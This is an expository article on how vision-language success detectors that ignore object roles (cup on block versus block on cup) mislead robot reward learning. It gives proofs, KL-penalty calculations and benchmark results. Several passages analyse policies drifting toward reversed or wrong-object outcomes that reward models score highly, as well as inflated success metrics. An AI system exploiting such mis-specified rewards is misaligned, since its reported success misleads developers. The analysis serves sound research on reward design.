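# Who-did-what-to-whom errors in language-specified goals for embodied agents

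## Goals in words, success detectors and swapped roles

A cup and a block stand on a table in front of a robot arm. The block is wide enough to rest across the cup's rim, so the arm can follow either "put the cup on the block" or "put the block on the cup". The two instructions use the same words, and both finished scenes have one object resting on the other. The scenes differ only in which object is on top.

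Engineers who train robots towards goals written in ordinary language now often use a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images together with text, to check the results. The model receives the instruction and some camera images and returns a score for how well the robot did. In bag-of-concepts scoring, this score depends on which objects, attributes and relations are present, but not on how they connect. If the instruction was to put the cup on the block, a robot that put the block on the cup would score just as high as one that followed the instruction. The term adapts a phrase from a 2022 paper by Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* found that several models of that time treated a caption much like an unordered bag of words.

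### From an instruction to a reward

A policy is the learned program that chooses the robot's actions from what it observes and, often, from an instruction. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy picks an action, the state of the world changes, and the training program hands out a number, the reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal version, in which the return of one run of the robot is the discounted sum of its rewards,

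$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t ,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, if it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

In a simulator, a programmer can compute $R$ from the positions of the objects, for example by checking that the cup's centre is above the block and that the two touch. In a real kitchen these coordinates are not available, writing a new rule for every new sentence is a lot of work, and human ratings of every attempt are expensive. A success detector can supply $R$ instead. It is a model that judges from images or video whether the robot carried out the instruction, and it becomes a reward model when its judgements are used as the training signal.

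The words of an instruction can therefore affect a policy in two ways. The policy may take the instruction as an input, and the reward depends on the instruction through the detector. When engineers train a policy for one fixed goal and give it no text, as Rocamonde and colleagues did, the words affect the policy only through the reward.

### Two kinds of detector

An embedding-based detector turns text and image into vectors separately and scores how closely they align. The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs end up close together and mismatched pairs far apart. To score the cup and the block, a text encoder $f$ first turns the instruction $l$ into a list of a few hundred numbers. This happens once, because the instruction does not change during the run. At each step an image encoder $g$ turns the current camera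 image $x$ into a list of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$s(l,x) = \frac{f(l)\cdot g(x)}{\|f(l)\|\,\|g(x)\|}$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

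This crude recipe can work surprisingly well. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, using single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each of five poses, a human rater judged all 100 runs successful. Standing on one leg and crossing the arms failed completely. But all eight goals involve only one body, with no second object whose role could be swapped with it.

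What would a cosine score need in order to handle the cup and the block? Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the text vectors of "cup on block" and "block on cup", and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the image vectors of the two matching scenes, all scaled to length 1. Scoring both scenes under both instructions is a role-swap test, and a detector that passes it gives each instruction's own scene the higher score. So the two matched scores together must exceed the two mismatched ones. The gap between them works out as

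$$u_1\!\cdot v_1 + u_2\!\cdot v_2 - u_1\!\cdot v_2 - u_2\!\cdot v_1 = (u_1-u_2)\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

If the text encoder maps both sentences to the same vector, the first bracket is zero, so the gap is zero for any pair of images. The gap is also zero for any wording if the image encoder maps both scenes to the same vector, because the second bracket is then zero. Even when both encoders produce different vectors for the swapped roles, the gap is zero if the two differences are orthogonal. We therefore cannot tell from a role-blind score which encoder is at fault, or whether either is.

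A generative detector processes the instruction and images as one input and produces an answer, a grade or a probability of success. It can therefore combine the word "cup" with a particular region of an image before it produces a score. This allows the detector to be sensitive to roles but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

The simplest output is a yes or a no. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) treats success detection as question answering. Human raters marked the moment of success in recorded runs, which the researchers cut into eight-frame clips. They then trained Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, to answer questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They chose a generative model over a CLIP-like one because they expected it to handle unfamiliar language better.

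Other detectors return a grade. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces the prompt for RoboReward, a reward model for robots that grades from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress that violates a major requirement or more than one requirement, and a 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. The rubric doesn't cover the right arrangement with the objects swapped. A strict grader would presumably give the block on the cup a 1, and a lenient one a 3. If the grades are rescaled linearly to rewards from 0 to 1, a 1 becomes 0 and a 3 becomes 0.5.

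A third group skips the written answer and takes the probability that the model assigns to it. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, gives the model an instruction, ten frames from the main camera and a last frame from any other camera. The model's final layer assigns a raw number to each possible next word, and the detector keeps only two of them, $z_1$ for "true" and $z_0$ for "false". A two-way softmax turns these into a probability of success,

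$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T}+e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}} ,$$

with small corrections $b_0$ and $b_1$ and a constant $T$, which Chen set to 0.9 so that the probabilities would better match observed success rates. With no corrections, a lead of 2 for "true" gives a probability of about 0.90. Chen's prompt counts a wrong task or an incorrect placement as a failure, so by that standard the block on the cup should score near zero when the instruction asked for the reverse. Whether the model applies the standard is a separate matter.

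*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score without any extra training. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True". A variant that used the probability of the instruction's own words, given the video, worked less well. The researchers suspect this is because the word "apple" is probable whenever an apple is in view, whether or not anyone has peeled it. If they are right, the variant was close to a bag-of-concepts score built from a generative model, and the fault lay in how they queried the model.

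### Roles and four kinds of error

A role is the part that an object plays in a relation, and the object that plays it is the role's filler. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* (Hafri, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates roles with a cat on a mat and a mat on a cat. Both scenes have the same objects and the same relation of support, but the located object and the reference object are swapped. People seem to separate relations from fillers even at a glance. In the paper's experiments, participants watched a fast stream of photographs for one target, such as a phone in a basket. They responded by mistake more often to a knife in a cup than to a marker on a garbage can, although neither picture shares an object with the target. A bag-of-concepts score captures the fillers and the relation but not which filler plays which role.

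An instruction to a robot also assigns a second pair of roles. In "Put the cup on the block", the cup is the located object in the finished scene and also the object to move, while the block stays where it is. A robot can get one pair of roles right and the other wrong, so we need to distinguish two kinds of reversal, in addition to two simpler errors.

| Error | Instruction | What the robot does | Images that can expose it |
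|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Put the cup on the block | Puts a nearby ball on the block | The last one |
| Wrong relation | Put the cup on the block | Sets the cup down beside the block | The last one |
| Role reversal | Put the cup on the block | Puts the block on the cup | The last one |
| Reversal of the mover | Put the cup behind the block | Pulls the block forward, in front of the cup | One from before and one from after |

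Training experiments have studied wrong-object failures the most. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines them as runs in which the robot performs the requested action on a distractor while the requested task fails. In its main example, the instruction names the middle drawer but the robot opens the upper one, which the reward model Robometer can score as highly as opening the correct drawer. This error closely resembles role reversal. The middle drawer and an open drawer are both in view, so every concept in the instruction is present and only the connection between "middle" and "open" is wrong. The same is true of the ball on the block, as long as the cup is nearby. But a detector might confuse two drawers, or two similar shades of red, and still tell top from bottom, so evidence about wrong objects is relevant to role reversal but doesn't settle it.

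Wrong relation and role reversal are easy to confuse because both leave the right objects in the wrong arrangement. *VALSE* (2021), an early benchmark for vision-language models, tests them separately. One test replaces only the preposition in a caption. Another swaps the participants in an action, so the model must distinguish whether the man or the woman in the picture is shouting. A model could pass the first test by recognizing what "on" generally looks like and still fail the second every time.

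In a study of wording, *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a robot moved the wrong object. They tested policies that generate robot actions together with predictions of what the cameras will show next. In one simulated run, the robot was supposed to place a cube behind a bowl. It grasped the bowl instead and left the cube on the table, but the cube still ended up behind the bowl. The success check passed the run because it compared only where the objects were, not how they got there. The check was an exact geometric rule with access to the true positions, so no failure of vision was involved. Abbas and colleagues chose the run as an illustration and do not use it to estimate how common the error is. But it means that a detector given only the final image would miss this error even if it were perfectly sensitive to roles in that image.

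The final scene cannot reveal role reversal when the relation is symmetric, meaning that it holds from $a$ to $b$ exactly when it holds from $b$ to $a$. "Next to" is symmetric, so "put the cup next to the block" and "put the block next to the cup" have the same correct final scenes, and a detector that judges only the final scene is right to score them alike. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed "near" and "next to" from their test of swapped captions for this reason. The robot may still have moved the wrong object, such as the block instead of the cup, but only a comparison with the starting scene would show this.

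"Left of" and "behind" are not symmetric, but they depend on the viewpoint. Abbas and colleagues define directions from the robot's position, and left in the camera image may not be left for the robot. A wrong verdict on "left of" could therefore come from confusing viewpoints rather than roles. "On" is neither symmetric nor dependent on the viewpoint, which makes the cup and the block a cleaner test than most.

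A noun's role also differs from its position in the sentence. "The block is under the cup" names the block first but describes the same scene as "the cup is on the block". A detector that had only learned to assume the first noun is the object on top would pass the simple swap but fail on this paraphrase.

### Where the verdicts go

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four uses for a detector's verdict: as a reward in training, as a filter on training data, as a measure for comparing policies, and as a trigger for retrying. Developers typically treat the verdict as correct in all four. A false positive, meaning a high score for an outcome that does not satisfy the instruction, causes different harm in each. Suppose the instruction is "cup on block" and the detector accepts a block on a cup. In an evaluation, this error inflates the policy's success rate. In a data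 filter, it lets a recording of the wrong stack into the training set, labeled with the wrong sentence. If the detector decides when to retry, the robot leaves the block where it is and goes on to the next step. If the verdict serves as a reward, the policy receives a high reward each time it builds the wrong stack, and training favors whatever behavior earns a high reward.

These uses are current practice. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 tracks progress from live video so that a robot can retry a failed step or move on. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the model as a high-level brain for robots. In Google's tests, it sorted frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, with 57.4% accuracy. In training, *RoboReward* (2026) reports that reward models that were more accurate on recorded robot runs also produced better policies, in simulation and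 on real robots, and that even small reward errors can affect how much a policy improves.

The detectors' overall accuracy depends heavily on the test. Navasardyan and colleagues ran 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Newer models scored higher on a narrower test of 268 attempts by a single type of robot arm, where Chen measured 93.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 95.2% for RoboJev. RoboJev fell to 78.2% on laboratories and robots absent from its robot-specific training. None of these averages measures role reversal separately. If swapped outcomes are rare in a test set, a detector can score well on it even if it confuses the roles of the cup and the block.

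There are three competing views of what follows for a policy that learns from such a detector. The first is that a reward which scores the two stacks alike cannot teach a policy to prefer the one the instruction names. This has a short proof. The second is that the fault is temporary. Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations as a reward model. The third is that the fault lies in the policy. The best support for this view comes from *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested object choice rather than roles. Ten trained policies followed every instruction on only 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes, compared with 16% for a chooser that ignores instructions.

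## Why a reward that ignores roles cannot teach a reversed goal

The proof behind the first view uses general results about training from published papers. Applying them to swapped roles is new here, and the numbers for the cup and the block are illustrations, not measurements.

### One score for two instructions

Suppose an embedding-based detector computes the vector of an instruction by adding up one fixed vector per word, wherever the word stands. With $w$ for the word vectors, "put the cup on the block" becomes

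$$f(l_1) = w_{\text{put}} + w_{\text{the}} + w_{\text{cup}} + w_{\text{on}} + w_{\text{the}} + w_{\text{block}} .$$

The reversed instruction $l_2$, "put the block on the cup", has the same six terms in a different order, and order does not affect a sum. So $f(l_1) = f(l_2)$, and therefore $s(l_1,x) = s(l_2,x)$ for every image $x$, including images from the middle of a run, such as the gripper hovering over the cup. Every run thus has the same reward at each step, and the same return, under both instructions.

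Real text encoders are more complicated than this, but sums are a serious approximation to them. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) approximates the text vectors of vision-language models by sums of what it calls ideal words. Its scheme has a separate set of vectors for each slot in a phrase, though, and that matters here. "Cup" as the first noun may have a vector $a_{\text{cup}}$, and "cup" as the second noun a different vector $b_{\text{cup}}$. The two instructions then differ by

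$$f(l_1)-f(l_2) = (a_{\text{cup}}-b_{\text{cup}}) - (a_{\text{block}}-b_{\text{block}}) .$$

This is zero only if moving from the first slot to the second shifts both nouns' vectors by the same amount, so an encoder can be perfectly additive and still distinguish the two instructions. The simple model with one vector per word is the special case in which the shift is zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that training on image-caption pairs does little to teach models such distinctions, because models could match images to captions well even with the words shuffled.

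The rest of the argument depends only on the two instructions receiving equal scores, not on sums of vectors. It therefore also applies to a generative detector that returns the same probability of success for both.

### Two goals become one learning problem

An engineer could train two policies, one for each instruction, from the same weights on the same robot, without giving either policy any text. Because the two reward functions are identical, both training runs have the same setup, and any difference between the finished policies is due to chance. A better optimizer or ten times as many attempts would not change this.

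In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general framework for studying how much a source of data reveals about the true reward function. They group together all reward functions that would produce the same data, and they show that an ambiguity in an intermediate object carries over to everything computed from it. In our case, the unknown is the intended goal and the intermediate object is the detector's table of scores. The engineer computes the trained policy from this table, so if both goals produce the same table, they produce the same policy.

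This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an engineer who only wants an optimal policy doesn't need to distinguish between reward functions that have the same optimal policies. The two goals for the cup and the block do need to be distinguished, because no run can end with each object on top of the other, so a policy that is optimal for one goal always fails at the other.

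This gives a simple bound. Let $a$ be the probability that a run ends with the cup on the block, and $b$ the probability that it ends with the block on the cup. If the policy behaves the same way under both instructions, its success rate is $a$ under the first and $b$ under the second. The two outcomes exclude each other, so

$$a + b \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a+b}{2} \le \frac12 .$$

A policy that always puts the cup on the block reaches the bound, with a success rate of 100% on that instruction and 0% on the reverse. A developer who looked only at the 50% average might think the robot understands both instructions but carries them out clumsily. The bound assumes that success depends on the final scene, and it doesn't hold for symmetric relations such as "next to", where the average could reach 100%.

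A policy that takes the instruction as an input can act differently under the two instructions, so the bound no longer applies directly. But every such policy has a mirror image, which responds to each instruction as the original responds to the other. If both instructions come up equally often in training, a role-blind detector gives both policies the same total reward. Their average success rates add up to at most 1, because whenever one succeeds by building a stack, the other builds the same stack under the opposite instruction and fails. So a policy can succeed more than half the time, but only if something other than the reward leads training to it rather than to its mirror image.

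### The easier stack wins

A detector that ignores word order could give each stack the same score under both instructions and still score one stack higher than the other. We first consider the simpler case, in which the two finished stacks also score the same as each other.

A reward that ignores roles has no single best solution. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) explains that when rewards are 0 or 1, every policy that produces only outcomes with reward 1 earns the maximum, whatever mixture of them it produces. A robot that always builds the right stack, one that always builds the reversed stack and one that flips a coin to choose between them therefore all earn the same reward.

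In practice the starting point settles the matter. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized learner that chooses directly among outcomes and climbs the gradient of expected reward in tiny steps. If $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$, and its advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

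$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j .$$

Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage, which is positive as long as some runs score lower. The right-hand side is then positive whenever outcome $i$ is the more common of the two. Training reinforces the more common outcome more often, so its lead over the other grows.

Suppose a policy is meant to put the block on the cup. Balancing a block across a rim is tricky, so at first the policy succeeds in only 2% of attempts. It puts the cup on the block in 10% and builds no stack in 88%. Solving the equations for these three outcomes shows that the success rate first doubles, to about 4%, while the rate of reversed stacks climbs past 50%. This early improvement could easily mislead a developer, because success then declines. By the time only 1% of runs end without a stack, 98% end with the reversed stack and 0.9% with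 the correct one, which is less than half its initial share.

Real policies choose joint movements, not outcomes from a menu, so these figures only show the direction of the drift.

### Training with a penalty for change

Engineers often start from a policy that already has useful skills, and they don't want training to wreck its grip on a cup for the sake of a slightly higher score. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the new probability $\pi(y)$ of each outcome $y$ with the initial probability $\pi_0(y)$:

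$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it becomes large if the new policy often does what the initial one rarely did. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) ,$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the price of change. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it chase the reward.

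This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each initial probability by a factor that depends only on the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} ,$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\ln Z + \beta\ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$, and put the result into the objective. The initial probabilities cancel, leaving

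$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other policy does as well. Dymetman gives this proof for single outputs, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the equivalent one for whole trajectories, so $y$ can also stand for an entire robot run.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the initial policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. A reward that scores both stacks alike is evidence that fits either stack equally well. It can rule out the hypothesis that the robot builds no stack, but it does not change the odds between the two stacks.

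When we use the formula to take the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities, $Z$ cancels. If the rewards are equal, the exponential factors cancel too, so the outcomes keep their initial ratio at every value of $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) state this result in general form in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

Here is the calculation for "put the block on the cup", with $\beta = 0.25$ and a detector that gives 0.9 to a stack of the two objects, whichever is on top, and 0.1 to anything else.

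| Outcome | Before training | Score | Factor $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on cup (right) | 2% | 0.9 | 36.6 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Cup on block (reversed) | 10% | 0.9 | 36.6 | 3.66 | 64% |
| No stack | 88% | 0.1 | 1.49 | 1.31 | 23% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, $Z \approx 5.70$. Measured success rises more than sixfold, from 2% to 13%, which would look like good progress in a training log. The detector's average score rises from 0.20 to 0.72. Both stacks become much more common, but the reversed one is still exactly five times as common as the right one. If the developer also used the detector to measure success and counted every score of 0.9 as a pass, the policy would appear to succeed 77% of the time.

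Lowering $\beta$ can raise success to at most one in six, or about 17%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the runs without a stack disappear, but the other two outcomes remain in their old proportion of 1 to 5. The same policy appears to do well under the opposite instruction, with 64% success at $\beta = 0.25$ and a limit of 83%.

In theory, the penalty improves on the plain reward maximization of the previous example because it keeps the right outcome from disappearing. But the closed form describes the best possible policy for the objective, and training doesn't always reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. They tried several strengths of the KL penalty, and all but one of the runs ended up producing a single answer, in most cases the one that was likelier at the start. Dymetman's explanation is that a real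 network often cannot represent the ideal mixture exactly, and that when $\beta$ is small, an imperfect policy gains more by avoiding low-scoring outputs than by preserving the mixture. The ratio of five to one is therefore probably optimistic.

Some researchers have designed training methods to prevent such a collapse, but these would help only partly with the cup and the block. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the learner settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, this means 47% right, 47% reversed and 5% without a stack. Success is far above 13% but still below one half, as the bound requires. Treating both stacks as equally good is the right policy for a chemist who wants a variety of molecules, but a robot that does so ignores the part of its instruction that specifies which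 object goes on top.

### How much role sensitivity would be enough?

Exact role-blindness is an extreme case. A real detector may well give the right stack a slightly higher score than the reversed one, and then the proof no longer applies. How large would the difference have to be? For two outcomes with different rewards, the closed form gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(\text{right})}{\pi^*(\text{reversed})} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{right})}{\pi_0(\text{reversed})} + \frac{r(\text{right})-r(\text{reversed})}{\beta} .$$

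Setting the left side to zero gives the margin at which the two outcomes become equally common. GX-Chen and colleagues derived this condition for any two outcomes. In the example it is

$$r(\text{right})-r(\text{reversed}) = \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{reversed})}{\pi_0(\text{right})} = 0.25 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.40 .$$

So the detector would have to lower the reversed stack's score from 0.9 to 0.5 just to offset the robot's initial habit. Each stack would then account for 26% of runs. Raising the correct stack's score instead wouldn't work, because it would have to be 1.3, and the maximum is 1.

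Suppose a grader using the five-point scale described earlier gives the right stack a 5 and the reversed one a 3, as partial credit for having the right objects in the scene. These grades become rewards of 1 and 0.5. The margin of 0.5 is just enough to make the right stack more common than the reversed one, by a factor of about 1.5. If a stricter grader gives the reversed stack a 1, the margin is 1 and the right stack becomes about 11 times as common.

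However, the margin's effect depends on its size relative to $\beta$, which makes the first view weaker than it may seem. At $\beta = 0.05$, a margin of only 0.08 makes the two stacks equally common, and a margin of 0.2 makes the right one about 11 times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equally likely outcomes makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. In a small simulation with two good outcomes, they predicted that the optimal policy's preference would switch at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. So in principle, a detector that is barely sensitive to roles can teach a reversed goal, as long as its small margin favors the right stack. A small margin in the wrong direction would favor the wrong stack just as strongly. If the initial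 policy never produces the right stack, no finite margin is enough.

Equal average scores don't guarantee that the ratio stays the same either, because the formula averages $e^{r/\beta}$, not $r$, over runs that end in the same kind of stack, and those runs may score differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that rare high scores can dominate this average under strong optimization and reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose every right stack scores 0.9, while nine out of ten reversed stacks score 0.85 and the tenth scores 1.0. The right stack has the higher average, and at $\beta = 0.25$ training slightly improves its odds. But at $\beta = 0.02$ the occasional perfect score dominates the average, and the odds shift towards the reversed stack by a factor of about 15. A test for role-blindness in a detector therefore has to compare the whole distribution of scores, particularly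 the highest ones.

### When one scene scores higher whatever the text

A detector that ignores word order can still respond to the content of the image. Photographs of cups on flat things are presumably far more common than photographs of blocks balanced on cups, so a detector trained on such photographs might give the cup on the block a score of 0.9 and the block on the cup only 0.7, whichever of the two instructions it receives.

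With the same starting point and $\beta = 0.25$, the policy now ends with the cup on the block in 69% of runs and the block on the cup in 6%. The higher score for the familiar scene has raised success at "put the cup on the block" from 64% to 69% and cut success at "put the block on the cup" from 13% to 6%. An engineer who tried only the first instruction would conclude that the detector works well, and might even think it understands the sentence. Luo and colleagues found the same kind of preference in a study of wrong-object failures, where a reward model gave higher scores to stacks from one position for either of two similar cubes.

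The trade-off is exact, and it follows from the gap in the role-swap test, the two matched scores minus the two mismatched ones. Call this gap $G$. For each instruction, let the odds be the probability of the right stack divided by that of the reversed one. Adding the ratio formula for the two instructions gives

$$\text{odds}_1' \times \text{odds}_2' = \text{odds}_1 \times \text{odds}_2 \times e^{G/\beta} ,$$

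with a prime for the values after training. If the policy initially behaves the same way under both instructions, then $\text{odds}_1 \times \text{odds}_2 = 1$, because the right stack for one instruction is the reversed stack for the other. The detector with the familiar scene has $G = 0.9 + 0.7 - 0.7 - 0.9 = 0$. The product therefore stays at 1, and every improvement in the odds for one goal worsens the odds for its reverse by the same factor. Here the odds are about 11 to 1 for the first instruction and 1 to 11 for the second.

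Such a policy can favor the right stack under both instructions only if $G$ is positive. A positive $G$ does not guarantee this, because a strong initial habit or a strong preference for one scene can still push one of the two odds below 1. A good success rate on a single instruction does not show whether $G$ is positive.

### A policy that already responds to word order

The product formula also shows that the argument doesn't hold if the initial policy already distinguishes the two instructions. The product of the odds then starts above 1, and a role-blind reward doesn't lower it. Suppose that under each instruction the initial policy builds the right stack in 10% of runs and the reversed one in 2%. The calculation in the table then applies with the two rows exchanged. After training, the policy succeeds in 64% of runs under both instructions, although the detector never distinguishes the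 two stacks. Without a penalty, the idealized learner from earlier would reach 98%.

This is consistent with both the bound of one half, which assumed identical behavior under both instructions, and the inheritance result of Skalse and colleagues, which covers only what an engineer computes from the scores. A pretrained policy draws on a second source, such as demonstrations with correct descriptions. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each has information the other lacks. Here, the robot learns to finish a stack from the role-blind reward, and it learns which stack to finish from its earlier training. But the reward can't correct a policy whose earlier training left it with the wrong habit, as in the original example.

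Training on other instructions might also break the tie. The reverse of "put the spoon in the mug" is physically impossible, so even a role-blind detector gives a high score only to the right result. A policy trained on hundreds of such instructions could learn that the first noun usually names the thing to pick up, and it might then apply this to the cup and the block. The proof covers only the two instructions in isolation, so it neither establishes nor rules out this transfer.

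## Whether vision-language models can tell swapped descriptions apart

The proof matters in practice only if real detectors give the two stacks the same or nearly the same score. On the second view, early models such as CLIP did so because of a shallow fault that is fading in newer models. Most of the evidence comes from tests of swapped roles in photographs and captions, which researchers have run since 2022. Much of the fault looks shallow, at least for colors. But the tests compare different things, and some of the most encouraging results are the least relevant to a reward.

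### Early tests and a shortcut

Yuksekgonul and colleagues called their test ARO, for attribution, relation and order. The relation part has 23,937 cases and covers 48 relations, such as "behind", "inside" and "eating". In each case a model is given one photograph and scores two captions, for example "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scored the right caption higher in 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and most of the four models tested were near or below chance. BLIP, another model of that time, gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

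The order part mixes the true caption with four scrambled versions, so guessing gives 20%. CLIP picked the true caption 46% of the time on one collection of photographs and 59% on another. It was therefore somewhat sensitive to word order, but it often scored a scrambled caption above the true one.

One weakness of ARO is that its wrong captions can be implausible. Grass doesn't eat horses, so anyone can pick the right caption for the horse photograph without looking at it. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks from existing tests, including ARO, these models beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison.

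Hsieh and colleagues then built a cleaner test. They had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions, discarded any that were true of the picture, and removed cases until neither blind model had an advantage. On the 246 captions with swapped objects, the best CLIP model scored 67%, while humans scored 99%. When the wrong caption replaced an object instead of swapping two, the best model scored 97%.

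A CLIP model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 62% on swapped objects, the same as one with 102 million, so increasing CLIP's size offers little support for the second view. If better models remove the fault, they must improve on CLIP in some way other than size.

### Same picture or same instruction?

ARO and SugarCrepe both hold the picture fixed and vary the caption, whereas a reward scores the robot's successive outcomes against the same instruction during training. The policy learns from the differences between those scores.

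*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured both directions with 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption matches one of the photographs, so a model gains nothing by always preferring the more plausible sentence.

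A model scores all four combinations of caption and picture. Here is an invented set of scores for the cup and the block:

| Instruction | Scene with the cup on the block | Scene with the block on the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the block | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Put the block on the cup | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Winoground's text score compares the numbers in each column and counts an example as correct if each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. This detector passes because 0.90 is higher than 0.85 and 0.75 is higher than 0.70.

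The image score compares the numbers in each row, so each caption has to give its own picture the higher score. The detector gets the first row right and the second wrong. When the instruction is to put the block on the cup, it gives 0.85 to the reversed stack and 0.75 to the correct one. With the previous section's penalty for change and $\beta = 0.25$, training on this reward would make the correct stack less likely, multiplying its odds by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67, even though the detector picks the correct description of both scenes.

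An example counts toward the group score only if it passes both the text and image tests. If the scores for the four caption-image pairs are independent random numbers, the text and image scores are each 25%, because each test requires two comparisons to come out right, each with a 50% chance. The group score is 16.67%, because the two correct pairs must have the two highest scores, and that is one of six equally likely outcomes.

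CLIP had a text score of 30.75%, an image score of 10.50% and a group score of 8.00%. Human raters scored 89.50%, 88.50% and 85.50% on the same three measures. No model in the study reached chance on the image score, and the highest image score was 20.50%.

A model can do worse than random numbers if it scores one of the two pictures higher whatever the caption. It then gets one caption right and the other wrong every time, for an image score of zero. The detector from the previous section fails this way when it scores the familiar scene higher under both instructions, and CLIP's 10.50% suggests that CLIP often does the same. On pairs from the same photo series, which typically have the same people and a similar background, CLIP's image score was 0%. Two frames from a robot's fixed camera are presumably even more alike.

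The Winoground examples closest to role reversal are the 141 whose captions swap noun phrases. CLIP did no better on these. Its image score was 7.80%, compared with 90.78% for humans. Not all of Winoground is about roles, though. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording.

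All three scores also leave out the size of the difference. Only one of the models Thrush and colleagues tried matched the lightbulbs and plants correctly, and its margin was 0.00013. Even at $\beta = 0.001$, a reward margin that small would multiply the odds of the right outcome by only about 1.14.

### Why contrastive training permits role-blindness

CLIP learns from batches of $N$ images and their $N$ captions. It computes all $N^2$ similarities, and for each image it has to pick out the right caption. With $s_{jk}$ for the scaled similarity of image $j$ and caption $k$, the loss for one image is

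$$L_j = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{jk}}} ,$$

and a second loss does the same for each caption over the images. Suppose image $j$ shows a cup on a block. The other captions in the batch are probably about dogs, beaches and birthday cakes, so the words "cup" and "block" are enough to find the right one. A model that ignores roles can bring the loss close to zero. Only if "a block on a cup" happens to be in the same batch does the shortcut fail. The model then has to split the probability between two captions that it cannot tell apart, and the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

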